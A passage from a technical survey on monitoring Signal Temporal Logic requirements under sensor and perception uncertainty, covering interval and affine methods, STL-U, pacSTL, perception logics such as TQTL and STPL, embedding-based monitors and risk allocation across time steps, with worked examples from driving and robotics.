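Interval arithmetic treats every interval as a separate unknown, even when two of them describe the same quantity. In the earlier doubtful sample, d − 10 has the interval [−0.5, 2] and its negation has [−2, 0.5]. The formula "d ≥ 10 or not d ≥ 10" takes the maximum, which is [−0.5, 2], so interval STL leaves it undecided even though it is true for every possible distance. The lower end of −0.5 would require the pedestrian to be at 9.5 m for the first half of the formula and at 10.5 m or more for the second.

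This is called the dependency problem, and it also affects ordinary arithmetic. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x − x, which is zero whatever x is. If x is between −10 and 10, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −20 and 20. The same problem arises when a car computes closing speed from two distance estimates 0.1 s apart. If each estimate can be wrong by 0.5 m, their difference can be wrong by 1 m, and the speed by 10 m/s. But if the whole error is a fixed offset from a badly mounted camera, it cancels in the subtraction and the speed is exact.

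How much this matters depends on the formula. Baird and colleagues prove that interval STL gives the narrowest possible interval if the formula contains no "not" and every predicate's value never falls as the signal rises. The car's requirement meets both conditions. They also compared interval STL with an exact calculation in a simulated control task whose formula contained predicates and their opposites. The interval was as narrow as possible at 107 of 119 time steps, and at 116 it was no more than 10% too wide. The exact calculation took about ten times as long.

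### Keeping track of shared errors

Affine arithmetic avoids the problem by giving each unknown error its own symbol. In Finkbeiner and colleagues' example, x becomes x + 10ε, where ε is between −1 and 1. Subtracting x + 10ε from itself gives zero because both copies contain the same ε.

*A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* applies this to STL. A sensor's fixed offset gets one symbol for the whole run, and its random noise gets a new symbol at every sample. The monitor then works as follows:

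1. It writes an equation for each sample: the true value plus the offset plus the noise equals the reading.
2. It adds the limits on the offset and the noise.
3. It adds the STL formula, with a true-or-false variable for each part of the formula at each time.
4. It asks a constraint solver whether any true signal that fits the readings violates the formula, and whether any satisfies it.

The verdict is undecided if the solver finds both a signal that satisfies the formula and one that violates it, and definite if it finds only one of these. The solver finds no violation of "d ≥ 10 or not d ≥ 10", so that formula is true. The method is exact, meaning it returns "undecided" only when the readings leave both possibilities open.

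In the paper's main example, a quantity must stay between 2 and 5, and the sensor's offset and noise can each be up to ±0.5. If the sensor reads 5.7 at one sample and 1.6 at another, the true values lie in [4.7, 6.7] and [0.6, 2.6]. Both intervals partly overlap the permitted range, so interval STL gives an undecided verdict. But if the first value was at most 5, the reading was at least 0.7 too high. Noise explains at most 0.5 of that, so the offset was at least 0.2. If the second value was at least 2, the reading was at least 0.4 too low, so the offset was at most 0.1. No single offset meets both conditions, so the quantity left the permitted range at least once, although the monitor cannot determine when. The paper prints the second reading as 2.6, but an offset of 0.5 would then fit the requirement, so the example only works with a lower reading.

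This refinement does not help with the car's requirement, which sets only a lower limit. The offset that is worst for one sample is therefore worst for all of them, and the interval method already accounts for that case. Tracking the offset helps when a formula has both upper and lower limits or compares values at different times.

The solver can also use a model of how the system moves. In a second example, the state turns by 45 degrees at each step, with small disturbances, and one coordinate must stay at or above 0.2 for five samples. Four steps make half a turn, so a coordinate that starts at 0.2 or more ends below 0.05 even with the most favourable disturbances, and the requirement must fail. Intervals around the two available readings left the verdict undecided, but the constraint solver took 9.4 ms to determine that the requirement fails.

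Exact monitoring is NP-complete, so its running time could grow very quickly as formulas and signals get longer. The proof relies on readings that carry no information, and *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* argues that real sensors are rarely that bad. Memory is a more practical limit. A monitor that runs for hours cannot keep a new symbol for every sample, so Finkbeiner and colleagues merge symbols where this loses nothing. For example, 5ε₁ + 5ε₂ can become 10ε if neither symbol appears anywhere else. But their live monitor checks each moment separately, so it can miss a contradiction between two moments. In their warehouse robot example, the live monitor raised no alarm, while a solver with the complete record proved that the robot had left its permitted area.

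All of these methods need limits on the error. *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* takes them from the sensor's data sheet, which it treats as a contract between the manufacturer and the designer of the monitor. A neural network that estimates distances from images comes with no such contract, so its error limits must be obtained another way.

### Taking the band from a neural network

In Signal Temporal Logic with Uncertainty (STL-U), Ma and colleagues derive the band from the network's own forecasts. A recurrent neural network predicts a sequence of future values from past ones. They run it many times, each time randomly switching off or reweighting some of its connections, which turns it into an approximate Bayesian network that gives a distribution instead of a single answer. The outputs vary between runs, and the monitor fits a normal distribution to them at each future time. A chosen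 confidence level, such as 95%, turns each distribution into an interval, and the intervals together form the band.

In STL-U, a band strongly satisfies a predicate if every value in it does, and weakly satisfies it if at least one value does. Operators combine these verdicts in the usual way, except that "not φ" is strongly satisfied when φ is not weakly satisfied. A formula that is weakly but not strongly satisfied corresponds to an undecided verdict in interval STL. Ma and colleagues suggest strong satisfaction for safety requirements and weak satisfaction for softer goals such as saving energy. The dependency problem remains, since a band from 9.5 to 12 m weakly satisfies "d ≥ 10 and d < 10", which no distance can satisfy.

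The monitor can also compute the confidence levels at which a formula is strongly true. If the forecast for d is 12 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, the interval reaches down to 10 m at a confidence of about 95%, so "d ≥ 10" is strongly true at any lower level. For an "always" formula, the confidence limit is the lowest one among the moments the formula covers.

A very wide band nearly always contains the truth but leaves many verdicts undecided, so Ma and colleagues chose how many connections to drop by checking how well the verdicts on the band matched the verdicts on what really happened. They measured the match with F1, which is 1 when there are no false positives or false negatives. On the Chinese air-quality data, their two versions scored 0.81 and 0.76, and the best of six other ways of choosing scored 0.65. On the New York traffic data, their versions scored 0.67 and 0.68, and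 the best alternative scored 0.51.

They also tried STL-U in a simulated New York with ten city services and 390 requirements on matters such as noise, traffic and air quality. When a service proposed an action, the monitor checked the predicted consequences before the control centre approved it. Over 30 simulated days, emergency vehicles waited 20 s on average without a monitor, 14 s with a single forecast checked by plain STL, and 10 s with STL-U. The last two systems also used different predictors, so the logic alone may not explain the improvement from 14 s to 10 s.

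The published definition divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs, which gives an interval for the average forecast, not for the value that will occur. For a forecast of 12 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, 30 runs would give a 95% band from about 11.6 to 12.4 m. A band meant to contain 95% of the network's own forecasts would run from about 10 to 14 m. More runs would narrow the published band further without making the pedestrian more predictable. The paper's rule for working backwards to a confidence level uses the full standard deviation, so it is inconsistent with the published definition.

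Dong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction*, added robustness intervals to STL-U, with the same rules as interval STL. They used it to forecast blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes. One requirement is that glucose always stay above 70 mg/dL. If the predicted band runs from 60 to 80 at one time and from 40 to 65 later, the robustness intervals are [−10, 10] and [−30, −5]. Their minimum is [−30, −5], so the requirement is violated even if glucose stays at the top of the band.

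Dong and colleagues used 30 simulated patients to compare this monitor with plain STL applied to the middle of the same band. The table gives the F1 score and the average warning time before glucose became too low or too high.

| Patients | Warning, middle of band | Warning, whole band | F1, middle of band | F1, whole band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1.2 min | 23.0 min | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Adolescents | 9.2 min | 23.1 min | 0.78 | 0.71 |
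| Children | 10.6 min | 18.7 min | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Longer warnings are expected, because the edge of a band crosses a limit before its middle does. The F1 scores are a better test of whether those warnings were useful, and the whole band scored worse for adolescents. Dong and colleagues think this may be because the simulated adolescents' glucose varied more and was harder to predict.

When insulin doses were adjusted using the monitor's results, adults spent 96.3% of the time in the safe range, compared with 90.9% under a standard controller, and children spent 74.8%, compared with 63.6%. The standard controller makes no such forecasts, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from using a band.

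### Learning the set from samples: pacSTL

The bands in STL-U are only as reliable as the network's estimate of its own uncertainty. In pacSTL, Krasowski and colleagues instead test their set on fresh data before using it. The "pac" stands for "probably approximately correct", a kind of guarantee from statistical learning theory.

A reachable set contains the states that a system can be in at a given time, and a reachable tube is the sequence of these sets over a run. Krasowski and colleagues estimate the tube from examples. They simulate 1,500 runs with random starting states and disturbances, and fit an ellipsoid, a stretched and tilted ball, around the states at each time step. They then simulate another 1,500 runs and use the number that leave the tube to calculate an error level ε. With a confidence of at least 1 − β, the tube will contain a new run from start to finish with probability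 at least 1 − ε:

P( P(run stays in the tube) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − β.

The inner probability is over the new run, and the outer one is over the random draw of test runs. Krasowski and colleagues set β to one in a billion, so in practice only ε matters.

The monitor next solves two optimization problems for each predicate at each time step to find the smallest and largest values of the predicate's function over the reachable set. These two values are the endpoints of the predicate's interval. The monitor then uses the rules of interval STL to combine the predicates' intervals into one for the whole formula.

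Optimizing over a tilted ellipsoid can give a much narrower interval than bounding each coordinate separately. Suppose a car locates itself and a pedestrian on the same slightly misaligned map. Each position could be wrong by up to 1 m, and the best estimate of the distance between them is 12 m. With separate intervals, the distance is between 10 and 14 m. But the two errors mostly move together, and using an ellipse with a correlation of 0.9 narrows the range to about 11.6 to 12.4 m. Optimizing over the ellipsoid removes much of the dependency problem within a single predicate, but the problem remains between predicates and between times because interval STL still combines the resulting intervals.

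The main theorem of pacSTL extends the tube's guarantee to the formula. If a run stays in the tube, each predicate's value is inside its interval at every time step, and the formula's robustness is inside the final interval because interval STL is sound. The run stays in the tube with probability at least 1 − ε, so the robustness is in the final interval with at least that probability. The proof does not depend on the choice of formula, so one tested tube covers every formula about those states, including formulas written later.

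The optimization has to find the true smallest and largest values, or the interval may be too narrow. Krasowski and colleagues therefore use linear and quadratic predicates and say that other functions may need additional state variables or special algorithms.

### The quadrotor and the two vessels

Krasowski and colleagues first tested pacSTL on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, over 5 seconds in steps of 0.25 s. The quadrotor must never fly above 1.5 m. Within the first second, it must reach 0.85 m and stay at least that high from then on. At every step, either its speed or its rate of rotation must be low.

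For comparison, they computed the robustness of 1,500 runs directly, took the range of the results, and tested that range on another 1,500.

| | pacSTL | Direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness interval | 0.0350 to 0.1305 | 0.0631 to 0.1195 |
| Error level ε | 0.0912 | 0.0222 |
| Average run time | 0.4 s | 6.6 s |

Both intervals are above zero, so both methods find the requirement true. But direct sampling guarantees that about 97.8% of flights satisfy it, compared with 90.9% for pacSTL, and gives an interval about 40% narrower.

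pacSTL's guarantee is weaker largely because the method is cautious, not because of a real difference in safety. Krasowski and colleagues simulated another 150,000 flights, and the robustness of every one was inside the pacSTL interval. A flight that briefly leaves the tube counts against the guarantee even if this has no effect on the formula. The interval also combines the worst values at different times, which may come from different flights.

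The run times make pacSTL look faster than it is for a single formula. Direct sampling took 6.6 seconds, including 6.1 seconds to generate the samples. The 0.4 seconds for pacSTL excludes the time to generate the samples needed to build and test the tube. Without sample generation, direct sampling takes about 0.5 seconds and pacSTL about 0.4.

If the formula changes, for example because the minimum height becomes 0.95 m, pacSTL can reuse the same tube, whereas Krasowski and colleagues say that the direct approach needs new samples. That is too pessimistic for a few formulas fixed in advance, because an engineer could store the 3,000 simulated flights and evaluate each new formula on them. With β at one in a billion, testing even a thousand formulas this way would reduce confidence by a negligible amount. pacSTL has a clearer advantage when there are too many possible formulas to list, or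 when someone chooses them after looking at the data.

In Krasowski and colleagues' second experiment, two vessels meet head-on, and one repeatedly checks whether the other will be in front of it and closing fast enough to collide. The predicates depend on the first vessel's own position and heading, so they change at every step. They computed the other vessel's reachable sets in advance, with an error level of 0.0412 for the whole tube, then moved and rotated these sets to fit the current situation. Each evaluation looked 2.5 seconds ahead and took 82 ms on average, fast enough to use during the encounter.

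This formula describes danger, so "true" means the vessel should take evasive action. A cautious vessel acts as soon as the upper end of the robustness interval is positive, because at least one possible future is dangerous. A less cautious vessel waits until the whole interval is positive. The cautious runs took 142 time steps and the others took 147. The experiment shows how a controller can use an undecided verdict, but four runs of one encounter are too few to show which policy is safer.

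### Reducing the caution

An undecided verdict may mean that the system really could either satisfy or violate the formula, or only that the reachable set is too large. *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic* (Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto, 2025) distinguishes these cases for systems with a known mathematical model. Its method labels each undecided stretch of time with the reachable sets that caused it. It then recalculates only those sets, using smaller time steps, or extends the simulation if it was too short. In a later presentation, *Confidence-Based Signal Temporal Logic and Application to Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, the same three researchers report that this was seven times faster than refining without the labels. *Fast Constraint Extraction for Corrective Control under STL Specifications* (Besset, Tillet and colleagues,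 2026) uses similar labels to find the smallest change in a system's control that would make an undecided formula true.

The bounds can remain conservative even after refinement. In one example from the presentation, a neural network steers a car with random errors in its steering and throttle. Besset and colleagues chose a set of possible errors with a total probability of 0.853 and proved that the car meets its requirement for every error in the set. Given the model, this guarantees a probability of success of at least 0.853, while random simulation estimated it at about 0.98. An engineer who needs a guarantee of 95% would have to cover more of the possible errors.

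Direct sampling is the better choice for an engineer with one fixed requirement and plenty of runs, because it gives a narrower interval and a lower error level for the same data. A reachable tube is more conservative, but it is worth using when the requirement depends on the car's current position, as it usually does in traffic.

Neither method has solved the problem of uncertain camera outputs. The quadrotor and vessel experiments used simulated states and no learned sensor, and conditions did not change between building the tube and using it. A similar tube around a network's distance estimates would again require runs with known true distances, and the tube would become very wide if the tracker followed the wrong pedestrian. If this happens in 10% of runs, a tube with an error level of 0.0912 must include some of those runs, so "always at least 10 m" may be undecided even on a clear day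 with the pedestrian far from the car.

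## Writing the requirement in terms of what the sensor produces

The repairs so far all keep the requirement as a statement about the distance to the pedestrian, and change how the computer handles uncertainty about that distance. An engineer can instead write the requirement about the learned sensor's output, which the computer can read exactly. If the detector marked a pedestrian in one image and nothing in the next, both facts are certain, whatever was on the road. A requirement on the output therefore has a definite verdict, without probabilities or intervals, but it is hard to work out what that verdict means for the pedestrian.

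### When nobody can write the predicate

The distance d has an agreed definition, even if the car cannot measure it, but some requirements involve quantities that have none. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must not drop an object until it reaches a deposit box. To write this requirement in STL, an engineer needs a function μ that is at least zero exactly when the gripper is holding the object. The engineer could base μ on the force on the fingers, but pressing the gripper on the table also produces a force. Basing μ on the gap between the fingers fails when the object rests on top of them.

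If the robot has only a camera, the engineer must also train a detector for "holding" or design a feature extractor by hand. Each module makes its own errors, needs its own calibration and may stop working in a new setting. A later requirement about "dropping" may need another module. The network that controls the robot may never compute any of these quantities, because it turns each image into a long list of numbers and chooses actions from that list. Kapoor and colleagues call this a "fundamental mismatch" between learned representations and the physical variables in existing logics.

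PrSTL could require that μ be at least zero with 95% confidence, but someone would first have to define μ and find a distribution for it. This objection is much weaker for a requirement like "at least 10 m", where the quantity is clear and only its value is uncertain.

One way to avoid the problem is to keep the detectors and write requirements on the labels and bounding boxes they output. A more radical way is to compare images with each other instead of naming quantities.

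### Requirements on boxes, labels and identities

For each image, or frame, the detector and tracker list the objects they found. Each entry gives the object's identity number, class, confidence score between 0 and 1, and bounding box (a rectangle around it in the image). STL can handle a fixed number of objects by giving each property of each object its own signal, but *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) points out that it cannot handle a list whose length changes from frame to frame.

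*Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles Using Quality Temporal Logic* (Dokhanchi, Amor and colleagues, 2018) introduced timed quality temporal logic (TQTL), which adds the ability to refer to "every object in this frame" or "some object in this frame". A TQTL formula can also store the current frame under a name, so that a later part of the formula can compare an object's confidence in that frame with its confidence in another. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) introduced spatio-temporal perception logic (STPL), which adds operations on regions, such as the overlap of two boxes. An STPL formula can require, for example, that a car's box overlap its own earlier box.

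One of their requirements is that a newly detected object must still be there in the next two frames, if those frames come within a second. Slightly shortened, the formula is:

□ ∀i@x. ( new(i) → □( (τ − x ≤ 1 and F − x ≤ 2) → ∃j. j = i ) )

The first part means "always, for every object i in the current frame, which we call x". The condition new(i) is true if no object in the previous frame had the same identity. The terms τ − x and F − x are the seconds and frames since x. The last part requires some object in the later frame to have identity i.

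Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked this on six images from KITTI, a public driving dataset, using the output of the detection network SqueezeDet. These are the first two frames, 0.04 s apart.

| Frame | Identity | Class | Confidence | Left and right edges (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | car | 0.88 | 58, 220 |
| 0 | 2 | cyclist | 0.75 | 479, 690 |
| 0 | 3 | pedestrian | 0.63 | 522, 632 |
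| 0 | 4 | pedestrian | 0.64 | 861, 954 |
| 1 | 1 | car | 0.88 | 61, 217 |
| 1 | 2 | cyclist | 0.57 | 493, 699 |
| 1 | 3 | pedestrian | 0.64 | 877, 972 |

The requirement fails because object 4 is missing from frame 1. The pedestrian is almost certainly still there under a new number, since the last box in the table covers about 80% of object 4's earlier box. The box that vanished is the old number 3, which lay entirely inside the cyclist's box and was probably a second detection of the rider. The formula counts object 3 as present throughout, although the number jumped 355 pixels to the right. The verdict correctly indicates an error in the output but identifies the wrong object.

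STPL assumes that the tracker gives each object a unique identity. Hekmatnejad and colleagues write that dropping this assumption would require probabilistic reasoning, which they leave out. As a partial substitute, they suggest treating two detections as the same object if their boxes overlap and their classes agree. This rule would match the pedestrian correctly but lose track of the cyclist, whom the network labels a pedestrian in frame 2.

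Such formulas are also easy to get wrong. One requirement in *PerceMon* is that an object's boxes in successive frames overlap by more than 30%. The published formula requires the previous frame to contain some object such that, if it has the same identity, the boxes overlap. Any object with a different identity meets that condition, so the formula is true whenever the previous frame contains a second object. Requiring an object that both has the same identity and overlaps would fix the formula.

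### What the checks found

Checks of this kind need no human labels, because they compare the output only with itself. *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, 2019) used TQTL to test two popular detectors, SqueezeDet and YOLO, on driving videos. According to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where several of the researchers worked, the most common failures were missed and misclassified objects, and phantom objects were also common. In one case, the network mistook a cyclist seen from behind for a pedestrian, because the tyre looked like a thin vertical line.

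A stricter check can find more violations. One formula in Arizona State University's *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, a patent on TQTL, allows for confusion between cyclists and pedestrians. For five frames after detecting a cyclist, the network must either still report a cyclist or report a pedestrian within 40 pixels of the original position, in both cases with confidence above 0.6. The example video met this relaxed requirement. The relaxation does no harm if the rest of the car's software predicts the same path for both classes, but Uber's software in Tempe predicted different paths for them.

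Hekmatnejad and colleagues use the Tempe crash to motivate the stricter requirement that an object keep its class once it has one. On the NTSB's timeline, this requirement would have been violated 5.2 seconds before impact, four seconds earlier than the STL requirement on predicted paths. However, the cyclist in the six KITTI images also changed class, within 0.08 s, and a car that braked for every such change would be unusable. Hekmatnejad and colleagues mention a milder version that requires the right class in at least four out of five frames.

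They also applied STPL to the human-made labels for KITTI's images. The formula allows an object detected with high confidence, and not near the edge of the image, to disappear only if another object hides it. In 17 of the 21 sets of images, the check found cars whose "largely occluded" labels were inconsistent with the other labels. In one set of 390 images, it found three frames with such inconsistencies in less than two seconds. These inconsistencies matter for the other approaches too, because engineers use labels like these as the truth when they measure a sensor's errors.

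The time needed to check a formula depends mainly on how many objects it compares at once. On 200 frames with up to 24 objects each, a formula about single objects took 0.008 s, while one that compared the boxes of pairs of objects took 64 s. The *PerceMon* tool runs while the car is driving, and took about half a millisecond per frame with ten objects in a simulator. Its developers measured only computing time, not how many perception failures the tool would catch or how often it would raise a false alarm.

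### Consistent output can still be wrong

A detector that never finds anything satisfies every requirement that begins "for every object", because there are no objects to check. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' data contain a milder case. One requirement is that if a pedestrian's confidence is above 0.8, it must not fall below 0.7 in the next second. The six images satisfy it only because no pedestrian's confidence exceeds 0.8, though the highest is exactly 0.80.

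A consistency check also misses steady errors. If a badly mounted camera makes every pedestrian appear 2 m too far away, the boxes still move smoothly from frame to frame. Such shared errors cause the most missed violations, and they are the ones a consistency check is least able to detect.

A detection can, however, disappear for good reason. In *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, Yang and Deshmukh show six frames of a street scene in which the boxes around pedestrians disappear, partly because other objects hide the pedestrians. Once an engineer has allowed for such cases, a violation is good evidence that some of the output is wrong, but a pass is only weak evidence that the output is right. A pass also doesn't show whether the car is far enough from the pedestrian.

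The check is therefore most useful alongside a monitor for the distance. If the tracker's numbers have just jumped, d may be wrong, and the computer can treat "always d ≥ 10" as undecided. Estimating how often the car will be safe also requires relating the detector's errors to the car's behaviour. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* does this with confusion matrices, which record how often a detector mistakes each class for another, and uses them to calculate the probability that the whole system meets a safety requirement. This calculation again requires labelled images.

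### Comparing images instead of naming quantities

Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), which Kapoor and colleagues introduced in May 2026, does not use boxes or labels. Ashish Kapoor, one of its authors, had introduced PrSTL with Sadigh ten years earlier. PrSTL made a predicate's parameters random, whereas ETL replaces the physical quantity in the predicate.

An encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector of numbers, called an embedding. Training tends to place images of similar scenes close together. To express "holding the object", an engineer supplies one or more target images in which the gripper is holding it. The monitor then does the following at each time step:

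1. It computes the embedding z of the current camera image.
2. It measures the distance from z to the embedding of each target image, and takes the smallest.
3. It counts the predicate as true if this distance is at most a threshold ε.

The robustness of the predicate is ε minus the distance. "Not", "and", "always" and "eventually" work as in the STL table, except that "always" and "eventually" have no time intervals. In Kapoor and colleagues' example, the targets show an object the gripper has not grasped, and the threshold is 0.409.

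| Time step | Distance to nearest target | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.327 | 0.082 |
| 13 | 0.374 | 0.035 |
| 14 | 0.403 | 0.006 |
| 15 | 0.427 | −0.018 |

"Always not grasped" has the robustness of the worst step, −0.018, so it is false. The gripper does grasp the object at step 15. (The paper prints −0.019, probably because it rounded the distances.)

ETL thus restores the definite signal that STL needs, because the distance between two embeddings can be computed exactly at every step. The uncertainty now lies entirely in whether a distance below 0.409 means "not grasped".

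This also makes the margin hard to interpret. Unlike the car's margin of 0.4 m, a robustness of 0.006 in the embedding space has no physical meaning, and it would change with a different encoder. The monitor has no undecided verdict, so it reports "eventually reach the goal" as violated until the robot gets there.

### Setting the threshold

Kapoor and colleagues set ε using recorded runs in which they know when the concept was present. One method tries the observed distances as thresholds and keeps the one with the best F1 score, which balances false detections against missed ones. The other chooses the threshold by conformal prediction, which guarantees a minimum probability, such as 90%, that the predicate will be true at every step of a new run where the concept is present. This guarantee holds if the new run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones.

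The guarantee covers only missed detections, so a threshold large enough to make the predicate always true would also satisfy it. This limitation is acceptable when the predicate describes a danger, such as "near the obstacle", because a false detection then only causes a false alarm. For "always holding the object", the guarantee protects against the wrong error. If the monitor wrongly accepts a step as "holding", it can miss a drop, and a larger threshold makes this more likely. An engineer who wants to catch drops should instead use target images of a dropped object.

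### Agreement with the true state

Kapoor and colleagues tested ETL by comparing its verdicts with those of a monitor that had access to the true state. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 means no false or missed detections.

| Setting | What the monitor had to recognize | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | reaching goal A | 0.85 |
| Simulated car | entering zone C | 0.80 |
| Simulated robot arm | stacking blocks | 0.897 |
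| Simulated robot arm | sorting blocks by colour | 0.593 |
| Simulated robot arm | picking up and placing an object | 0.961 |
| Real robot arm, five tasks | phases of each task | 0.813 on average |
| Real robot arm, 15 recordings | holding | 0.666 |
| Real robot arm, 15 recordings | releasing | 0.258 |

The simulated car was the easiest setting, with 100 runs in one fixed scene and an encoder from a model trained for a similar task. For goal A, the ETL monitor agreed with the true state at 98.6% of time steps, but the other figures imply that the car was at A in only about 5% of them, so a monitor that always output "not at A" would have agreed about 95% of the time. With the conformal threshold, the monitor detected 93% of true arrivals at A, up from 83% without it. For zone C, which the car was supposed to avoid, the share detected fell slightly, from 94% to 92%.

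On the simulated arm, Kapoor and colleagues compared ETL with two methods that learn what successful runs look like and flag anything unusual. ETL had the best average, 0.817 against 0.790 and 0.751, but was clearly ahead only on stacking. All three methods did poorly on sorting, and one of the others scored 0.992 on picking and placing.

The five real tasks come from DROID, a large collection of recordings of robot arms in ordinary surroundings. ETL's scores ranged from 0.968 for placing an object on paper to 0.531 for a chain of four actions, and it got the order of the phases right in four of the five tasks. It was compared with Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model that received a description of each phase and answered whether the robot had completed it. Qwen2-VL-2B averaged 0.390 and got the order right in two tasks, although it beat ETL on the four-action chain. It is a small model from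 2024, so the result does not show that ETL would beat a current one.

The monitor did worst on "releasing". It detected every real release, but only 16% of its detections were correct, and it agreed with the true state at only 16% of time steps, which implies that it evaluated the predicate as true in nearly every frame. Kapoor and colleagues report that the monitor identified the order "hold, then release" correctly in all 15 recordings. This is weak evidence that it can recognize the order, because they had chosen only recordings that contained a grasp followed by a release, and a predicate that is almost always true will be true at some point after any grasp.

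### Close in the embedding space, different in the world

The obvious objection to ETL is that two images can be close for reasons unrelated to the requirement. An encoder may place two images close together because the table and lighting are the same, even though the gripper holds a cup in one and hovers just behind it in the other. Kapoor and colleagues accept that closeness may not match the intended concept. Their main answer is calibration, which bases the threshold on measured agreement with the concept instead of a guess.

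This answer works only if some threshold separates the two cases. Suppose the gripper is holding the cup in two images, at distances of 0.30 and 0.50 from the target, and hovering behind it in a third, at 0.40. Any threshold that accepts both real grasps also accepts the false one. The conformal guarantee would still hold, but the predicate would be of little use. Calibration data can reveal this problem before anyone relies on the monitor, but fixing it takes a different encoder or different target images. For DROID, Kapoor and colleagues used an encoder trained on DROID itself because it separated the phases better than a general-purpose one. Finding a suitable encoder therefore replaces part of the work of building a detector for each task.

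Calibration also brings back the question ETL was meant to avoid, because someone has to decide in which recorded frames the gripper was holding the object. For many of the recordings, Kapoor and colleagues used the gripper's position reading and counted any value above 0.5 as "holding", so a gripper that closed on nothing would count too. Where the reading was not enough, they labelled the videos by hand. Labelling is still less work than defining a function for every situation, because a person can label examples of "holding" without knowing how to write a formula for it. But if the robot has a reliable gripper reading while it works, a plain STL predicate on that reading is simpler and more accurate.

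The failure on "releasing" has a more specific cause and may be easier to fix. An open gripper approaching an object looks much like an open gripper that has just let go. They differ in what happened before, which a single image does not show. Kapoor and colleagues define the true state as one in which the gripper is open and was holding something earlier. A temporal logic can express this with "open" as the image predicate and an operator for the order of events. The target images would then have to represent only what a camera can see in one frame.

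## Whether safety at each moment adds up to safety over the run

"Always at least 10 m away, with 95% probability" can mean two things. In PrSTL, it means that each of the 20 samples, taken by itself, is more than 95% likely to be safe. A passenger would probably take it to mean that the car is 95% likely to keep its distance for the whole two seconds. A guarantee for the whole run also covers each sample, because a run that is safe throughout is safe at every sample, but a guarantee for each sample does not ensure the same probability of safety over the whole run.

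### From one moment to twenty

Suppose each of the 20 samples is unsafe with probability 5%. The probability that at least one is unsafe cannot exceed the sum of the 20 probabilities, which is 100%. This rule, Boole's inequality, holds however the failures depend on each other. It leaves a guaranteed minimum of zero for the whole run, and the real probability can be that low. For example, a pedestrian might be certain to come within 10 m at exactly one of the 20 samples, each equally likely. Every sample is then safe with probability 95%, but every run violates the requirement. (PrSTL asks for strictly more than 95%, so its minimum is above zero, but it can be arbitrarily small.)

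If each of 20 samples is safe with probability 95% and the failures are independent, the whole run is safe with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a single error affects all 20 samples equally, as with a badly mounted camera, the samples are either all safe or all unsafe, and the whole run is safe with probability 95%.

The usual fix is to divide the tolerance among the samples. If each of the 20 samples is allowed a failure probability of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, Boole's inequality limits the failure probability of the run to 5%. For normally distributed errors, this raises the margin, the amount by which the estimated distance must exceed 10 m, from 1.64 to 2.81 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 1 m, the car must plan for an estimated distance of 12.81 m instead of 11.64 m. The table shows the effect. In the third row, half of the variance comes from an error common to all samples.

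| Failures at different samples | Run is safe, at 95% per sample | Run is safe, at 99.75% per sample | Smallest margin that makes the run 95% safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| never two in one run | 0% | 95% | 2.81 |
| independent | 36% | 95.1% | 2.80 |
| from half-shared errors | 66% | 97% | 2.64 |
| from one shared error | 95% | 99.75% | 1.64 |

Dividing the tolerance adds almost no unnecessary distance when errors are independent, but with a fully shared error, the car keeps an extra 1.17 standard deviations of distance for no benefit. An engineer who does not know how the errors are related has to design for the worst case.

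*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses the general rule, which lets the shares differ as long as they add up to no more than the tolerance for the run. If the car is close to the pedestrian at only four of the 20 samples, those four can share nearly all of the 5%, and the margin falls to 2.24.

More samples require a larger margin, but the margin grows slowly, from 3.48 standard deviations for 200 samples to 4.06 for 2,000. According to *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025), the extra factor grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of steps, and the method does not work in continuous time because the tolerance would have to be divided among infinitely many moments.

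The slow growth depends on the normal distribution's very thin tails. *Risk-Bounded Temporal Logic Control of Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems* (Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses a margin that is safe for every distribution with a given mean and covariance. For a tolerance η, the margin is √((1 − η)/η) standard deviations, which is 4.4 when the tolerance is 5% and 20 when it is 0.25%. An engineer who isn't willing to assume normal errors may therefore find that dividing the tolerance leaves no usable plan.

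Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, measured how inaccurate such shortcuts can be. In one test, a robot's path had a true collision probability of about 1%, but adding the probabilities at points along the path gave 22.7%, and multiplying as if the points were independent gave 20.4%. Checking more points raises both estimates further, because neighbouring points mostly fail together and each new point counts the same risk again. Multiplying can also understate the risk. It gives a 64% probability of a violation for the pedestrian who is certain to come too close at one sample.

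### The right-turn experiment

In Sadigh and Kapoor's right-turn simulation, the controller plans 20 steps, and at each step one of four statements about the other car's position must have a probability of at least 80%. Boole's inequality gives no useful bound on the risk over the whole plan, since 20 tolerances of 20% add up to 400%. If the steps were independent, the probability that the whole plan is safe could be as low as 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

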